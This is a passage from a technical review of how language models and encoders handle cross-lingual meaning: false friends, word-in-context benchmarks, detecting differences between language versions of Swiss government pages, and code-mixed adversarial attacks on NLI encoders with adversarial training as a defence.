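| BLOOMZ | 22 | 10 | 12 |

By this measure BLOOMZ drops from first to last. The other four tend to answer "same", especially when the spelling matches exactly. They labelled every identically spelled cognate correctly, but at most 9% of the identically spelled homographs. Llama 3.1 answered "same" for 71% of homographs and 72% of non-cognates, so it accepted false friends about as often as real translations that look different.

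Another task in the study asked models to choose between two meanings of a single word. For Spanish *embarazada*, the options were "pregnant" and the meaning of "embarrassed". Homographs were not consistently harder than other words in this task, so the models' trouble in the pair task may come more from relying on spelling than from gaps in vocabulary. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, though. Llama 2 averaged about 20% on English words, where guessing would give 50%, probably more because of the form of its answers than because of its English.

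### Models of 2026

The five models in that study have only seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Newer and larger models still have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) tested 16 LLMs on 1,858 Arabic–Hebrew word pairs. The two languages have different alphabets, but many of their words have matching consonants. For example, the consonants *l-ḥ-m* form the word for "meat" in Arabic and "bread" in Hebrew. The test also includes loanwords that mean the same thing in both languages, such as "sushi".

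One task, taken from StingrayBench, is to decide whether the first sentence, the second or both make sense. The right answer is "both" for cognates and loanwords, but only one of the two sentences for false friends.

| Model | True cognates (%) | Loanwords (%) | False friends (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.7 | 89.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5 | 94.3 | 50.8 |
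| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 17.0 | 19.3 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 93.1 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.1 | 82.7 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.4 did much better on false friends than the older GPT-4o, but still got about four in ten wrong. It often told false friends apart from true cognates, choosing "both" for 88.7% of the cognates and at most 42.3% of the false friends, so answer bias alone doesn't explain its score. DeepSeek-v4-pro got 50.1% of the false friends right, but this is less impressive because it rarely chose "both" for either type of word, and a model that always picked the Arabic sentence would also get 50%.

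In the other task, the model had to classify each word pair as true cognates, false friends or loanwords. From the words alone, GPT-5.4 recognised 47.0% of the false friends and DeepSeek-v4-pro only 1.1%. When Liang and colleagues added a sentence using each word correctly, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose from 81.9% to 92.0%. Its macro-F1, a score that gives the three categories equal weight, rose from 76.9 to 90.4, so the gain probably includes many false friends. GPT-5.4 seems to recognise most false friends when it sees the words used correctly, but to have more trouble noticing when a word is used wrongly.

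Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. If "bread" replaces "meat" in a sentence about shopping, the result may still make sense, and "both" would be a fair answer. The benchmark has no human score on the altered sentences, which would show how often this happens. Some of the word labels are also open to dispute, since a second annotator disagreed with the first on 15% of a sample of cognates and false friends. GPT-5.4's true error rate is therefore probably lower than the rate in the table. A lower rate would be more consistent with another 2026 finding, that frontier models cope with most vocabulary mismatches.

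Liang and colleagues conclude that LLMs rely too much on similar form, based partly on the finding that simpler methods recognised more false friends. When the only choices were true cognate and false friend, FastText, a collection of word vectors, identified 61.5% of the false friends and Gemma-4-31B only 43.1%. But FastText also called 38.2% of the true cognates false friends, compared with 11.1% for Gemma. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as was done for BLOOMZ, gives 23 points for FastText and 32 for Gemma. Gemma is therefore better at telling the two apart, but it tends to answer "cognate".

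### Which language's meaning the model prefers

If a model confuses two meanings, it might favour the one from the language it saw more of in training. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report such a preference for better-resourced languages, but their results are mixed. On true cognates, the largest mT0 model and one version of the Indonesian model Cendol favoured the better-resourced language of each pair, while BLOOMZ and the Llama 3 models favoured the less-resourced one. On false friends, the only items where two meanings compete, all the models had low bias scores.

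Tanwar and colleagues provide better evidence, though from only one model. They took sentences written for one word of a false-friend pair and replaced that word with the other. For example, "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child" was written for "balloon", but *balón* is Spanish for a ball. Llama 3.1 explained what the word meant, and two linguists recorded which meaning it gave.

When Spanish, French or German words appeared in English sentences, Llama 3.1 gave the English meaning, which fits the sentence, in 60–69% of cases. When English words appeared in Spanish, French or German sentences, the non-English meaning fit the context, but the model still gave the English one 62% of the time. A model that followed the context equally in both directions would have given the English meaning in only about a third of these cases. Part of the asymmetry could come from the non-English sentences,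 which the team produced with Google Translate and may have given weaker clues.

Models can also give a word in another language a meaning that only its English equivalent has. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. The French translation of "tie" was *cravate*, which means only a necktie. One model wrote a French sentence in which someone uses a *cravate* to pull a horse's saddle, as if the word also meant a rope.

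Another LLM checked the meanings against dictionaries. On average, it rejected between 20% (Apertus-70B) and 41% (Llama 3.1 8B) of each model's answers, and about 23% for both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model asked for five meanings of a word that has two must give some wrong ones, so these rates don't measure how often models make mistakes in normal use. About 70% of the rejected meanings appear in English dictionaries, so the models were often taking them from English.

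### Comparing a word's meaning in two contexts

Spotting false friends is a special case of deciding whether words in two languages mean the same thing in context. *AM2ICO* (Liu, Ponti and colleagues, 2021) tests this for English paired with 14 languages, from German and Chinese to Kazakh and Urdu. In one item, "Apollo" in an English passage about Moon-landing hoaxes matches the Chinese name for Apollo in a passage about testing spacecraft. In another, the English "Apollo" is the Greek god, so the answer is "different". The dataset labels two words as having the same meaning if they link to the same Wikipedia article, or to its version in the other language.

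An encoder could often answer such items without using the marked words. If both passages are about spaceflight, "same" is a good guess. To block this shortcut, Liu and colleagues took items whose answer was "same" and marked a different but related word in one passage. In the Chinese passage about spacecraft, for instance, they moved the mark from "Apollo" to "NASA", which changed the answer to "different". These adversarial items make up about a quarter of the dataset.

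They checked the effect by training the encoder mBERT on incomplete inputs, with either the marked words or their contexts removed. These are its accuracies for German and English:

| Test items | Full input (%) | Context only (%) | Marked words only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial items | 84.2 | 83.6 | 50.0 |
| With adversarial items | 80.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |

Hiding the words barely lowered the score without the adversarial items but lowered it by 6.4 points with them, so the full score now depends more on the words themselves. The adversarial items only partly remove the shortcut, because the score with the words hidden is still 73.6%, far above the 50% from guessing. They also make it easier to answer from the words alone, since "Apollo" and "NASA" are obviously different names.

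People averaged 90.6% across the 14 language pairs. When the team trained mBERT and the base version of XLM-R on all the pairs together, the better of the two trailed people by between 7 points (Russian) and 20 points (Arabic). The human scores come from small samples, but most of these gaps are too large for sampling error to explain. Both encoders are now old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

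A year earlier, encoders had seemed to perform much closer to human level. *XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences in the same language that share a word. In French, for example, *causticité* can describe a person's wit or an acid. The dataset extends an earlier English one to 12 more languages. In German, the large version of XLM-R scored 84.0%, while a human annotator scored 74% on a sample of 100 items.

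This result reflects the German items more than XLM-R's ability. When Liu and colleagues gave mBERT the German target word without either sentence, it scored 80.0%, compared with 81.0% on the full input. It had apparently learned which words tend to go with which answer. XLM-R's accuracy also fell to 72.5% on words that had not appeared as targets in its training data. The human score was low partly because the German items came from Wiktionary, and Raganato and colleagues could not filter out distinctions too fine for most readers. In Farsi, where an annotator selected the pairs by hand to keep the distinctions clear, people scored 97% and the best encoder 78%.

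The two datasets also differ in their sources, the length of their texts and the shortcuts they allow, so the difference between them can't be attributed to crossing languages alone. A proper monolingual control is possible because Liu and colleagues first built pairs within one language, then replaced one half of each with a passage in the other language. Scoring an encoder on both versions would show how much the replacement lowers its score.

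### Comparison with bilingual readers

Words that look alike also affect bilingual people, who read cognates faster than comparable words that exist in only one of their languages, and false friends more slowly or at the same speed. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, looked for the same pattern in four small language models, which they trained on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Dutch and 100 million of English.

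The four models differed in how they stored words with the same spelling in both languages, such as the cognate "winter" and the false friend "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. One model used the same starting vector in both languages for every such word. Another shared vectors only for cognates and loanwords, and a third only for false friends. The fourth kept nearly all words separate by language.

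As a stand-in for reading time, the researchers used surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | context)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Less expected words have higher surprisal, and people tend to read them more slowly.

Sharing a vector made cognates easier to predict than control words, as in people. But it also made false friends easier to predict, an advantage people don't show. The likely reason is frequency, since a shared vector is trained on both languages whether or not the meanings agree. When the analysis controlled for each word's frequency in Dutch and in English, the advantage for false friends was no longer statistically significant.

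The only model that matched the human pattern shared vectors for just cognates and loanwords, and it matched because the researchers had specified which words those were. Studies that use language models to simulate bilingual reading typically share vectors for all words spelled the same in both languages, the design that made false friends too easy. The human evidence is limited, however, because the false-friend sentences came from a 32-item reading experiment that found no significant difference between false friends and control words.

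Surprisal measures how expected a word is, so it doesn't show whether the model has understood the word. The study's measurements of the words' vectors are more relevant to the errors in the earlier tests. When "brand" had one starting vector for both languages, its representations in Dutch and English sentences stayed similar despite the different meanings. This may partly explain why Llama and Mistral treated identically spelled homographs as having the same meaning. It can't explain the errors on Arabic and Hebrew, where the words have different starting vectors because they are written in different alphabets.

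## Finding differences between language versions of government web pages

The tests described so far point the model to a possible difference by offering prepared candidates or marking a word. Someone who maintains a website in several languages has to find the differences first, and there may not be any. The German version of one page on the Swiss government portal admin.ch has a paragraph, missing from the English version, explaining that from 17 March 2022 smartphones will send their location automatically during emergency calls. A smaller difference on the same page is that the English text requires "any online retailer" selling radio equipment to Swiss customers to have an intermediary in Switzerland, while the German text requires this only of foreign websites.

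In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) tested whether models can find differences in meaning between language versions word by word. They used 224 pages from admin.ch and its subdomains, pairing each English version with the German, French and Italian ones. Earlier work had studied single sentences and paragraphs.

### Differences in sentences and paragraphs

Small differences in meaning are common even in text that developers treat as translations. For *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank*, Briakou and Carpuat (2020) had bilingual annotators compare 1,039 English–French sentence pairs from WikiMatrix, a collection that its developers mined from Wikipedia by comparing LASER embeddings. The annotators found no difference in meaning in 369 pairs, some difference in 418, and no relation between the sentences in 252.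 So 64% of the pairs differed, although the researchers had already filtered out obviously bad ones. In one pair, the English sentence calls "The Maple Leaf Forever" an unofficial national anthem, and the French one calls it an English Canadian patriotic song.

LASER's similarity score separated equivalent from differing pairs with an F1 of 53. (F1 combines the share of a method's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and 100 is perfect.) Briakou and Carpuat then trained mBERT to read both sentences together. They made training examples from good translations by deleting a phrase, replacing a phrase, or swapping a word for a more general or more specific one. The resulting model reached an F1 of 84. The comparison puts LASER at a disadvantage, because these pairs had already been selected as translations using LASER scores, which probably excluded the differences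 it detects easily. Still, training on artificial differences helped the model detect natural ones. Locating the differing words was harder, even for human annotators, whose word markings matched each other with an average F1 of only 34.

*X-PARADE* (2023) extends the task to 576 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, in English and either Spanish, Hindi or Chinese. Annotators marked each part of a paragraph as matching the other version, inferable from it, or new. For example, a Spanish paragraph says that hares fight only in the mating season, and the English one says that the European hare changes its behaviour in spring. A reader could infer the English statement from the Spanish paragraph, but not every annotator did. Annotators agreed fairly well on what was new and poorly on what was inferable. Outright contradictions were so rare that the dataset has no category for them. Contrastive tests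 on single sentences, which use errors such as wrong weekdays and reversed meanings, may therefore be poor evidence of how models handle the additions and omissions typical of real documents.

GPT-4 was the best system on this dataset, with an F1 of 79.3 for finding information in English paragraphs that was new relative to the Spanish ones. People scored 86.6, and labelling every word as new would score 61.7. As a partial check on the effect of crossing languages, GPT-4 was also given an English translation of the Spanish paragraph, which hardly changed its score (79.9). The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.9 points when the Spanish was translated and 9.6 when the Hindi was. Crossing languages seems to have reduced GPT-4's performance little on this pair, and to matter more for a weaker model and a language with less training data.

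### Marking the Swiss pages

The Swiss pages are longer, averaging about 400 words per version, with the longest over 2,800. For each language pair, two students read the versions side by side, marked the words that differed in either one, and scored each difference. Unmarked words count as 0. The guidelines illustrate the scale with examples from the site, some of which are translated here.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
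|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same meaning | (unmarked text) |
| 1 | An unimportant detail differs | "Swiss men and women" / "the Swiss electorate" |
| 2 | Some important information differs or is missing | "a degree in human medicine" / "a degree in medicine" |
| 3 | Not equivalent, but some details are shared | "heads of state and government" / "guests of state" |
| 4 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "last modified 08.02.2021" / "last modified 12.04.2024" |
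| 5 | Completely different, or absent from one version | the paragraph on emergency calls |

The students marked about 10–17% of words as different.

### How DiffAlign scores a word

The simplest method in the study needs no training on labelled differences. It is called DiffAlign and comes from Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*. An encoder processes text A and text B separately and gives every token its own vector, which also reflects the surrounding words. DiffAlign compares each token of A with every token of B, keeps the highest cosine similarity, and subtracts it from one:

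diff(aᵢ) = 1 − max over bⱼ in B of cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ))

Here h(aᵢ) is the vector of the i-th token of A. A word's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Swapping A and B gives the scores for the other text.

In this example, the English version of the budget sentence has "Monday" where the German has "Dienstag" (Tuesday). The cosines are invented, and the table leaves out the small words.

| | Ausschuss | billigte | Dienstag | Haushalt | Best match | Difference score |
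|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| committee | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| approved | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| budget | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Monday | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

"Monday" gets the highest difference score, so the method finds the error. The margin is small because the names of weekdays have similar vectors. A word from a missing paragraph usually has no close match, so it should stand out more.

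On a long page, a word can also match one in the wrong part of the other version. Suppose a later paragraph of the German page announces a press conference for Monday, and "Montag" there has a cosine of 0.95 with the English "Monday". The difference score for "Monday" then drops to 0.05, the lowest in the sentence, so the method misses the error.

The opposite mistake can happen when a translator expresses the same meaning with a different construction. *Predicate-Argument Structure Divergences in Chinese and English Parallel Sentences* (Tripodi and Liu, 2025) gives the example of "John broke into the room", which becomes "John forced the entry to the room" in Spanish. No single Spanish word corresponds to "broke", so DiffAlign might flag that word although no meaning is missing.

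### From synthetic documents to real pages

Before the dataset of Swiss pages existed, researchers tested such methods on synthetic documents. Vamvas and Sennrich started with pairs of English headlines and image captions in which annotators had already rated the similarity of each phrase. They added paraphrase pairs in which every word counts as unchanged, joined up to five unrelated sentences into each document, and changed the sentence order on one side. For the cross-lingual version, they translated one side of the headlines and captions with DeepL, a commercial translation service, and used existing human translations of the paraphrases. Only the English words have labels. Wastl and colleagues call this benchmark iSTS-RSD.

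Machine translation could have added or removed differences without changing the labels. Vamvas and Sennrich read 100 of the German translations and found one accuracy error, so translation errors probably had little effect for German. They also said they assumed that results on synthetic documents would roughly carry over to natural ones.

Wastl and colleagues tested that assumption. They ranked all words by a system's difference scores and by the annotators' scores, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Multiplied by 100, a score of 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the results for English and German:

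| System | Synthetic documents | Real pages |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAlign with LaBSE | 40.6 | 20.6 |
| DiffAlign with Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 41.6 | 20.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on synthetic English–German pairs | 58.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 43.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 29.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on synthetic English pairs | 81.6 | 3.9 |

Every system did worse on the real pages, and their ranking changed. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which was far ahead of the others on the synthetic test, fell below prompted GPT-4o. Training on 560 documents built the same way as the synthetic test had raised its score there from 15.8 to 81.6. Almost none of this gain carried over to the real pages, so the model had probably learned how the headlines, captions and paraphrases were labelled more than how to compare documents in general. Briakou and Carpuat's artificial differences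 may have transferred better because their training and test sentences both came from Wikipedia.

Wastl and colleagues conclude that good results on synthetic data can hide a failure to generalise. The table supports this for the fine-tuned models, but it doesn't show that the naturalness of the real pages causes the failure, because the two datasets differ in several other ways, as the team acknowledges. The real pages come from a different domain, differences between versions are rarer, and a pair of versions has about 770 words, compared with about 155 for a synthetic English–German pair.

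### Rarer differences lower the correlation

The smaller share of differing words lowers the scores even if a method is equally good at finding them. DiffAlign gives almost every word a slightly different score, but the annotators gave most words the same score, 0. The two rankings therefore can't match perfectly. If we ignore the grades from 1 to 5 and count words only as marked or unmarked, the correlation ρ is approximately:

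ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2A − 1)

Here p is the share of marked words, and A is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher difference score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives A = 0.5 and a correlation of zero. Perfect separation gives A = 1, but a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.79 on the synthetic documents, where 25–30% of words differ, and about 0.52 to 0.65 on the Swiss pages.

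LaBSE's score of 40.6 on the synthetic documents corresponds to an A of about 76%, and its 20.6 on the real pages to between 66% and 70%. It was therefore worse at separating marked from unmarked words on the real pages, but by less than the halved correlation suggests. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to the LLMs, because they can give many words the same score, as the annotators did. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's fall from 81.6 to 3.9 is also too large to come from the measure.

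### How reliable the human labels are

For each language pair, both students marked the same 25 pages, so their agreement can be compared with the models' scores on the same scale. Their scores correlated at 56.1 for German, 43.6 for French and 65.1 for Italian. The German figure was originally 9.4, but Wastl and colleagues judged one student's work to be below average and had a new annotator repeat it. Repeating the work was reasonable, but the change in the figure shows how much the benchmark depends on individual annotators.

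The annotators disagreed partly about how much text to mark. On the 25 shared German pages, one marked 348 stretches of text and the other 139. Sometimes both noticed the same difference, but one marked only the words that changed and the other marked the whole phrase. A model that finds the right difference can therefore lose points for choosing different boundaries.

Imperfect labels limit the score that any system could reach. If the two annotators' errors were independent and equally large, error-free German labels would correlate with either annotator's at about √0.56, or 0.75. The labels are therefore good enough to show that a system scoring 4 has missed most of what people marked, but they are less reliable for comparing systems a few points apart, especially in French. One version of DiffAlign, based on XLM-R, scored 1.5 on one annotator's French pages and 17.2 on the other's. The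 annotators worked mostly on different pages, so differences in either the labels or the pages could explain the gap.

### Understanding a page and labelling every word

It is less clear why the LLMs scored so low. Each had to list every word in both versions and give each word a number, which meant roughly 770 words for an average pair. A model could understand both texts and still lose track of its position in the list or start repeating the most common label.

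Format errors explain little of the result. GPT-4o returned the wrong number of labels for only 2.1% of texts, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for 7.4%. Wastl and colleagues cut or padded these lists to the right length. They also observed that the LLMs tended to mark too few differences, most noticeably near the end of a document and in the second of the two texts. We would expect this if the models were copying the label for "same" without checking each word. Document length probably doesn't fully explain the result, since scores declined only slightly from the start of a document to its end.

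The prompt may also have contributed. Wastl and colleagues asked the models to annotate "a pair of input sentences" and gave them three examples, all pairs of short English headlines. The human annotators had guidelines with examples from the Swiss site, and feedback on three trial pages. The researchers kept the prompt simple so that they could compare models. They doubt that a better prompt would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

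*X-PARADE* suggests that a different task format could help. In its test, GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, only had to write out the passages containing new information, and it scored within about seven points of people on English paragraphs of some 90 words. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nearly half the words in those paragraphs were new and the scoring was different. Still, the *X-PARADE* result is evidence that models of this generation can compare a Spanish or German text with an English one.

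In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) later asked GPT-5.4-mini to list which words in two texts correspond, first for single sentences and then for the same sentences joined into documents. The error rate, where 0 is perfect and 1 means that nothing is right, rose from 0.185 to 0.995 for English–French and from 0.399 to 0.935 for English–Chinese, although the English–Chinese documents average only about nine sentences. The model could match many of the words one sentence at a time, so its failure on documents must come largely from handling hundreds of numbered words in one answer.

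GPT-4o's score of 4.2 is therefore better evidence of how well it labels a whole page in one pass than of how well it understands the page. The LLMs in the Swiss study date from 2024 and early 2025. Wastl and colleagues did not test the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the real pages, citing limited computing resources. On the synthetic English–German documents, o3-mini had scored 44.8, the best result of any prompted model. The 2026 study ran no LLM on the Swiss pages. A fairer test would give a current model one section at a time and ask it to list the differences.

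### How much comes from crossing languages

The synthetic benchmark has a monolingual control, made of the same kind of shuffled documents with both sides in English. GPT-4o scored 61.2 on the English version and 43.0 on the English–German one. LaBSE fell from 49.7 to 40.6, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini from 87.9 to 81.6. The drop was much larger for a more distant language, with fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scoring only 35.4 on English and Japanese.

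For German, comparing texts in two languages instead of one lowered these scores by 6 to 18 points, and moving to the real pages lowered them by another 20 to 78. The Swiss pages have no monolingual control, so we can't tell how much of the second drop also comes from comparing two languages. Researchers could add such a control by marking the differences between an English page before and after an update.

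### Narrowing the search

The 2026 study also improved DiffAlign by limiting where a word can match. Its method, CTFAlign, first divides the table of cosine similarities into four large blocks, averages the values in each, and keeps the blocks that match best and their neighbours. It then halves the block size and repeats until the blocks are single tokens. This prevents a "Monday" near the top of the English page from matching a "Montag" in an unrelated paragraph near the end of the German one.

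With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, this raised the scores on the Swiss pages from 28.6 to 33.0 for English–German, from 15.6 to 18.9 for French and from 31.8 to 35.3 for Italian. The English–German starting score was already well above the 20.1 in the first study, probably because the team now took the vectors from a middle layer of the model instead of the last. They also scored only part of the pages this time. A simpler method, which favours matches at the same relative position in both documents, helped less and slightly lowered the Italian score. Relative position is a poor guide on pages like these because a missing paragraph shifts everything after it.

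By the formula above, 33.0 means that a marked word outranks an unmarked one about 75–82% of the time. The same method did better at finding text that machine translation systems had left out, scoring omitted words above other words 87% of the time in English–German documents. The datasets differ, but the result fits the expectation that missing text is easier to detect than altered text.

A tool with this accuracy could not check a government website by itself, but it might direct a bilingual editor to the right passages. In *Detecting Fine-Grained Semantic Divergences to Improve Translation Understanding Across Languages*, Briakou (2023) tested a related kind of highlighting with bilingual readers. The highlights helped them notice small differences in human translations and find more negation errors in machine translations. The highlights also marked some harmless differences in sentence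 structure, which an editor would have to recognise and ignore.

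## Mixed-language sentences built with machine translation to cause errors

Tan and Joty built mixed-language sentences to make encoders fail while keeping the meaning the same. People commonly mix languages in many places, including Singapore and Papua New Guinea. A Hindi–English example from Facebook, "Befitting reply to mere papa ne maaraa", says that the writer's father gave a befitting reply. Linguists call the language that sets a sentence's grammar the matrix language, and the one that supplies the inserted words the embedded language. Tan and Joty used English as the matrix language and inserted words from up to thirty others.

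Two attacks replaced words in XNLI items to mislead encoders that had learned natural language inference from English examples. The attacks found candidate replacements in different ways but searched through them in the same way.

### Single words and whole phrases

PolyGloss replaces single words with translations from bilingual dictionaries. A dictionary may list translations for several senses of a word, so PolyGloss keeps only those that also appear in a translation of the whole sentence. For "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river", a German dictionary lists both *Bank* (a financial institution) and *Ufer* (a riverside). The German translation of the sentence contains only *Ufer*, so PolyGloss discards *Bank*. This filter leaves about one candidate per word in each language, and none where the dictionary has no entry.

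Bumblebee takes phrases directly from the translations, so it doesn't need a dictionary. In one published example, the premise is "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis is "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". XLM-R correctly answered "entailment". The French translation of the hypothesis contains *les gens allaient* (the people were going). A word aligner, a program that links words to their counterparts in a translation, matched this phrase to "the people were traveling to". When Bumblebee substituted the French phrase to produce "We didn't know where *les gens allaient*", XLM-R changed its answer to "neutral", even though the French is, if anything, closer to the premise than the English it replaced.

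Both methods choose between candidates by the model's loss on the correct label y:

L(x′) = −log p(y | x′)

Here x′ is the altered item and p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. As an invented example, suppose XLM-R gives "entailment" a probability of 0.80 for the original, a loss of 0.22. If a German phrase lowers the probability to 0.60 and a French one lowers it to 0.35, the losses are 0.51 and 1.05. The search keeps the French version, then tries the candidates for the next part of the sentence. An attacker therefore needs the model's probabilities but not its internal workings.

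To keep its sentences readable, Bumblebee also rejects any swap that would continue a stretch of text in the same foreign language but break that stretch's grammar. This rule weakens the attack. On thirteen languages, the large version of XLM-R scored 11.31% with the rule and 5.22% without it.

For the standard XNLI languages, Tan and Joty took their phrases from the dataset's human translations, and they used machine translation for the languages they added. Machine translation alone would have been enough. With French as the only embedded language, the base version of XLM-R scored 49.00% when the phrases came from the human translations and 46.78% when they came from a translation system trained without any translated text.

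### The average mixture and the worst one

Tan and Joty compared these searches with a baseline that picks foreign phrases at random. The table shows accuracy on the fifteen XNLI languages, with Bumblebee as the search.

| Encoder | Ordinary items (%) | Random mixing (%) | Searched mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |
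| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |

The random score reflects typical use, and the searched score reflects a deliberate attack. They can differ widely because a search needs only one harmful mixture per item. Suppose a random mixture causes an error 10% of the time. If the mixtures were independent, trying 22 of them would produce at least one error on about 90% of items. With fourteen foreign languages, a sentence with only a few replaceable phrases has far more than 22 possible mixtures. The mixtures aren't independent, but the search also finds harmful ones more efficiently than random selection would.

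The score under attack therefore depends heavily on how many candidates the attacker can choose from. XLM-R base scored 55.42% when German was the only embedded language, 38.54% when Swahili was, and 12.53% when Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese were embedded together. Most people who mix languages use two, so the scores for one embedded language are a more realistic worst case than the 3.53% in the table.

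Random mixing may lower scores by more than the table shows. The ordinary scores are averages over fifteen languages, but the mixed sentences started as English, which these encoders handle better than most other languages. XLM-R base scored 81.32% on ordinary items in the English–French test, so random mixing probably lowers its score by more than the nine points in the table.

Keeping each language in its own script also makes the test easier. Hindi speakers who mix in English often write everything in Latin letters. When Tan and Joty converted the Hindi candidates to Latin letters, XLM-R large's accuracy under a Hindi-only attack fell from 61.35% to 41.97%.

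### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

An attack of this kind counts as a success only if the correct answer stays the same, but word aligners make mistakes. Tan and Joty found that their aligner often matched English "the" to Chinese 的, which marks possession. They say they cannot guarantee that Bumblebee preserves a sentence's meaning.

One published example seems to change the meaning enough that a reader could fairly give a different answer. The English premise and hypothesis are about a lending fund that receives interest on its money. In the Vietnamese–English version, the premise uses *lãi*, the word for interest on a loan, but the hypothesis uses *sự quan tâm*, which means interest in the sense of attention. The aligner may not have caused this, since XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, and "interest" is ambiguous in the hypothesis alone.

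Even a small share of such errors matters, because a phrase that changes the correct answer will usually raise the loss on the old answer. Faulty candidates are therefore more common among the sentences the search selects than among all candidates.

Tan and Joty reply to a version of this objection for PolyGloss. XLM-R large scored 6.06% without the translation filter and 28.28% with it, so a critic could say that the unfiltered attack worked mainly by inserting wrong senses. Tan and Joty therefore kept the filter and raised the number of languages from 13 to 31, and the score fell to 8.76%. They conclude that the filter had weakened the attack by leaving too few candidates, and that valid candidates are harmful enough when there are many.

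This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Adding languages also adds faulty candidates, and the translations used to filter the eighteen new languages were machine-generated. The argument also concerns word senses in PolyGloss, so it has little bearing on alignment errors in Bumblebee.

Better evidence comes from an encoder that Tan and Joty trained on mixed text. It answered 50.21% of the original Bumblebee items correctly, while the encoder that the items were built to fool got 3.53% right. Guessing would give about 33%, so many of the items must still contain enough information to recover the original answer. We can't tell from this how many are faulty. The simplest check would be to have bilingual readers label a sample, but the study has no such labels.

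### Counting shared words

Tan and Joty suspect that the encoders rely on lexical overlap, the words that two texts share. If a premise and hypothesis share many words, "entailment" is often a good guess, and a model can make it without comparing meanings. Translating some of the shared words would then remove the evidence the model was using. The idea came from K and colleagues (2020), who had found that mBERT did much worse when the two sentences were in different languages.

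The French example fits this account, because the hypothesis lost English words and the answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral". Another published example fits less clearly. Its premise mentions two or three aircraft arriving in a week, and its hypothesis is "There are never any aircraft arriving." Bumblebee changed the hypothesis to "从来没有 aircraft arriving", where the Chinese means "there have never been", and translated the opening of the premise into Russian and Swahili. XLM-R's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment".

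Word overlap alone doesn't explain this, because losing shared words should make "entailment" less likely. A more likely explanation is that XLM-R didn't recognize the Chinese word for "never", whose English equivalent strongly hints at a contradiction, and relied on the words that were still shared, "aircraft" and "arriving". If so, the model was using both negation and word overlap as shortcuts, and the attack disabled the negation shortcut.

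Tan and Joty also tested the overlap explanation without word swaps. They paired each premise with its hypothesis in a different, randomly chosen language. Both sentences were complete human translations, so alignment errors can't have affected the result. XLM-R base's accuracy fell from 74.06% to 66.09%.

The drop may also have happened because the encoder had trained only on pairs with both sentences in English, so it had never had to compare two languages at once. Even a model that doesn't count shared words could find this harder. Comparing items whose sentences share many words with items whose sentences share few could separate the two explanations. If the model relies on overlap, the drop should be concentrated in the first group. Tan and Joty don't break down their results this way.

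### Training on mixed text

If an encoder relies on shared words, training it on text with few of them should help. Tan and Joty call their version of this code-mixed adversarial training. For each sentence in an English example, they picked two languages, favouring those that had supplied the most phrases to successful attacks. They replaced each phrase with its translation about half the time. They made nine mixed copies of every example and went through the data once, so training took about as many steps as ten passes through the English data.

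Searching for a mixed sentence that causes an error for every training example would have taken far more computation, so the mixed copies are random samples. Many of them would not have caused errors in the encoder.

For comparison, they trained another copy of XLM-R base on full translations into the same languages, with no mixed-language sentences. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on the sentences that the original encoder got wrong and on new ones that Bumblebee found by searching for errors by each encoder.

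| Training data | Same language (%) | Different languages (%) | Old attacks (%) | Fresh attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 66.09 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Full translations | 77.25 | 72.01 | 29.44 | 7.04 |
| Mixed text | 77.10 | 75.46 | 50.21 | 12.63 |

Mixed text almost closed the gap between the first two columns without lowering ordinary accuracy. Full translations raised ordinary accuracy just as much but left a gap of more than five points, so exposure to more languages doesn't explain the whole improvement. Tan and Joty take this as a sign that the encoder learned features that depend less on language. It may also simply have been trained to compare sentences across languages, which would be just as useful in practice.

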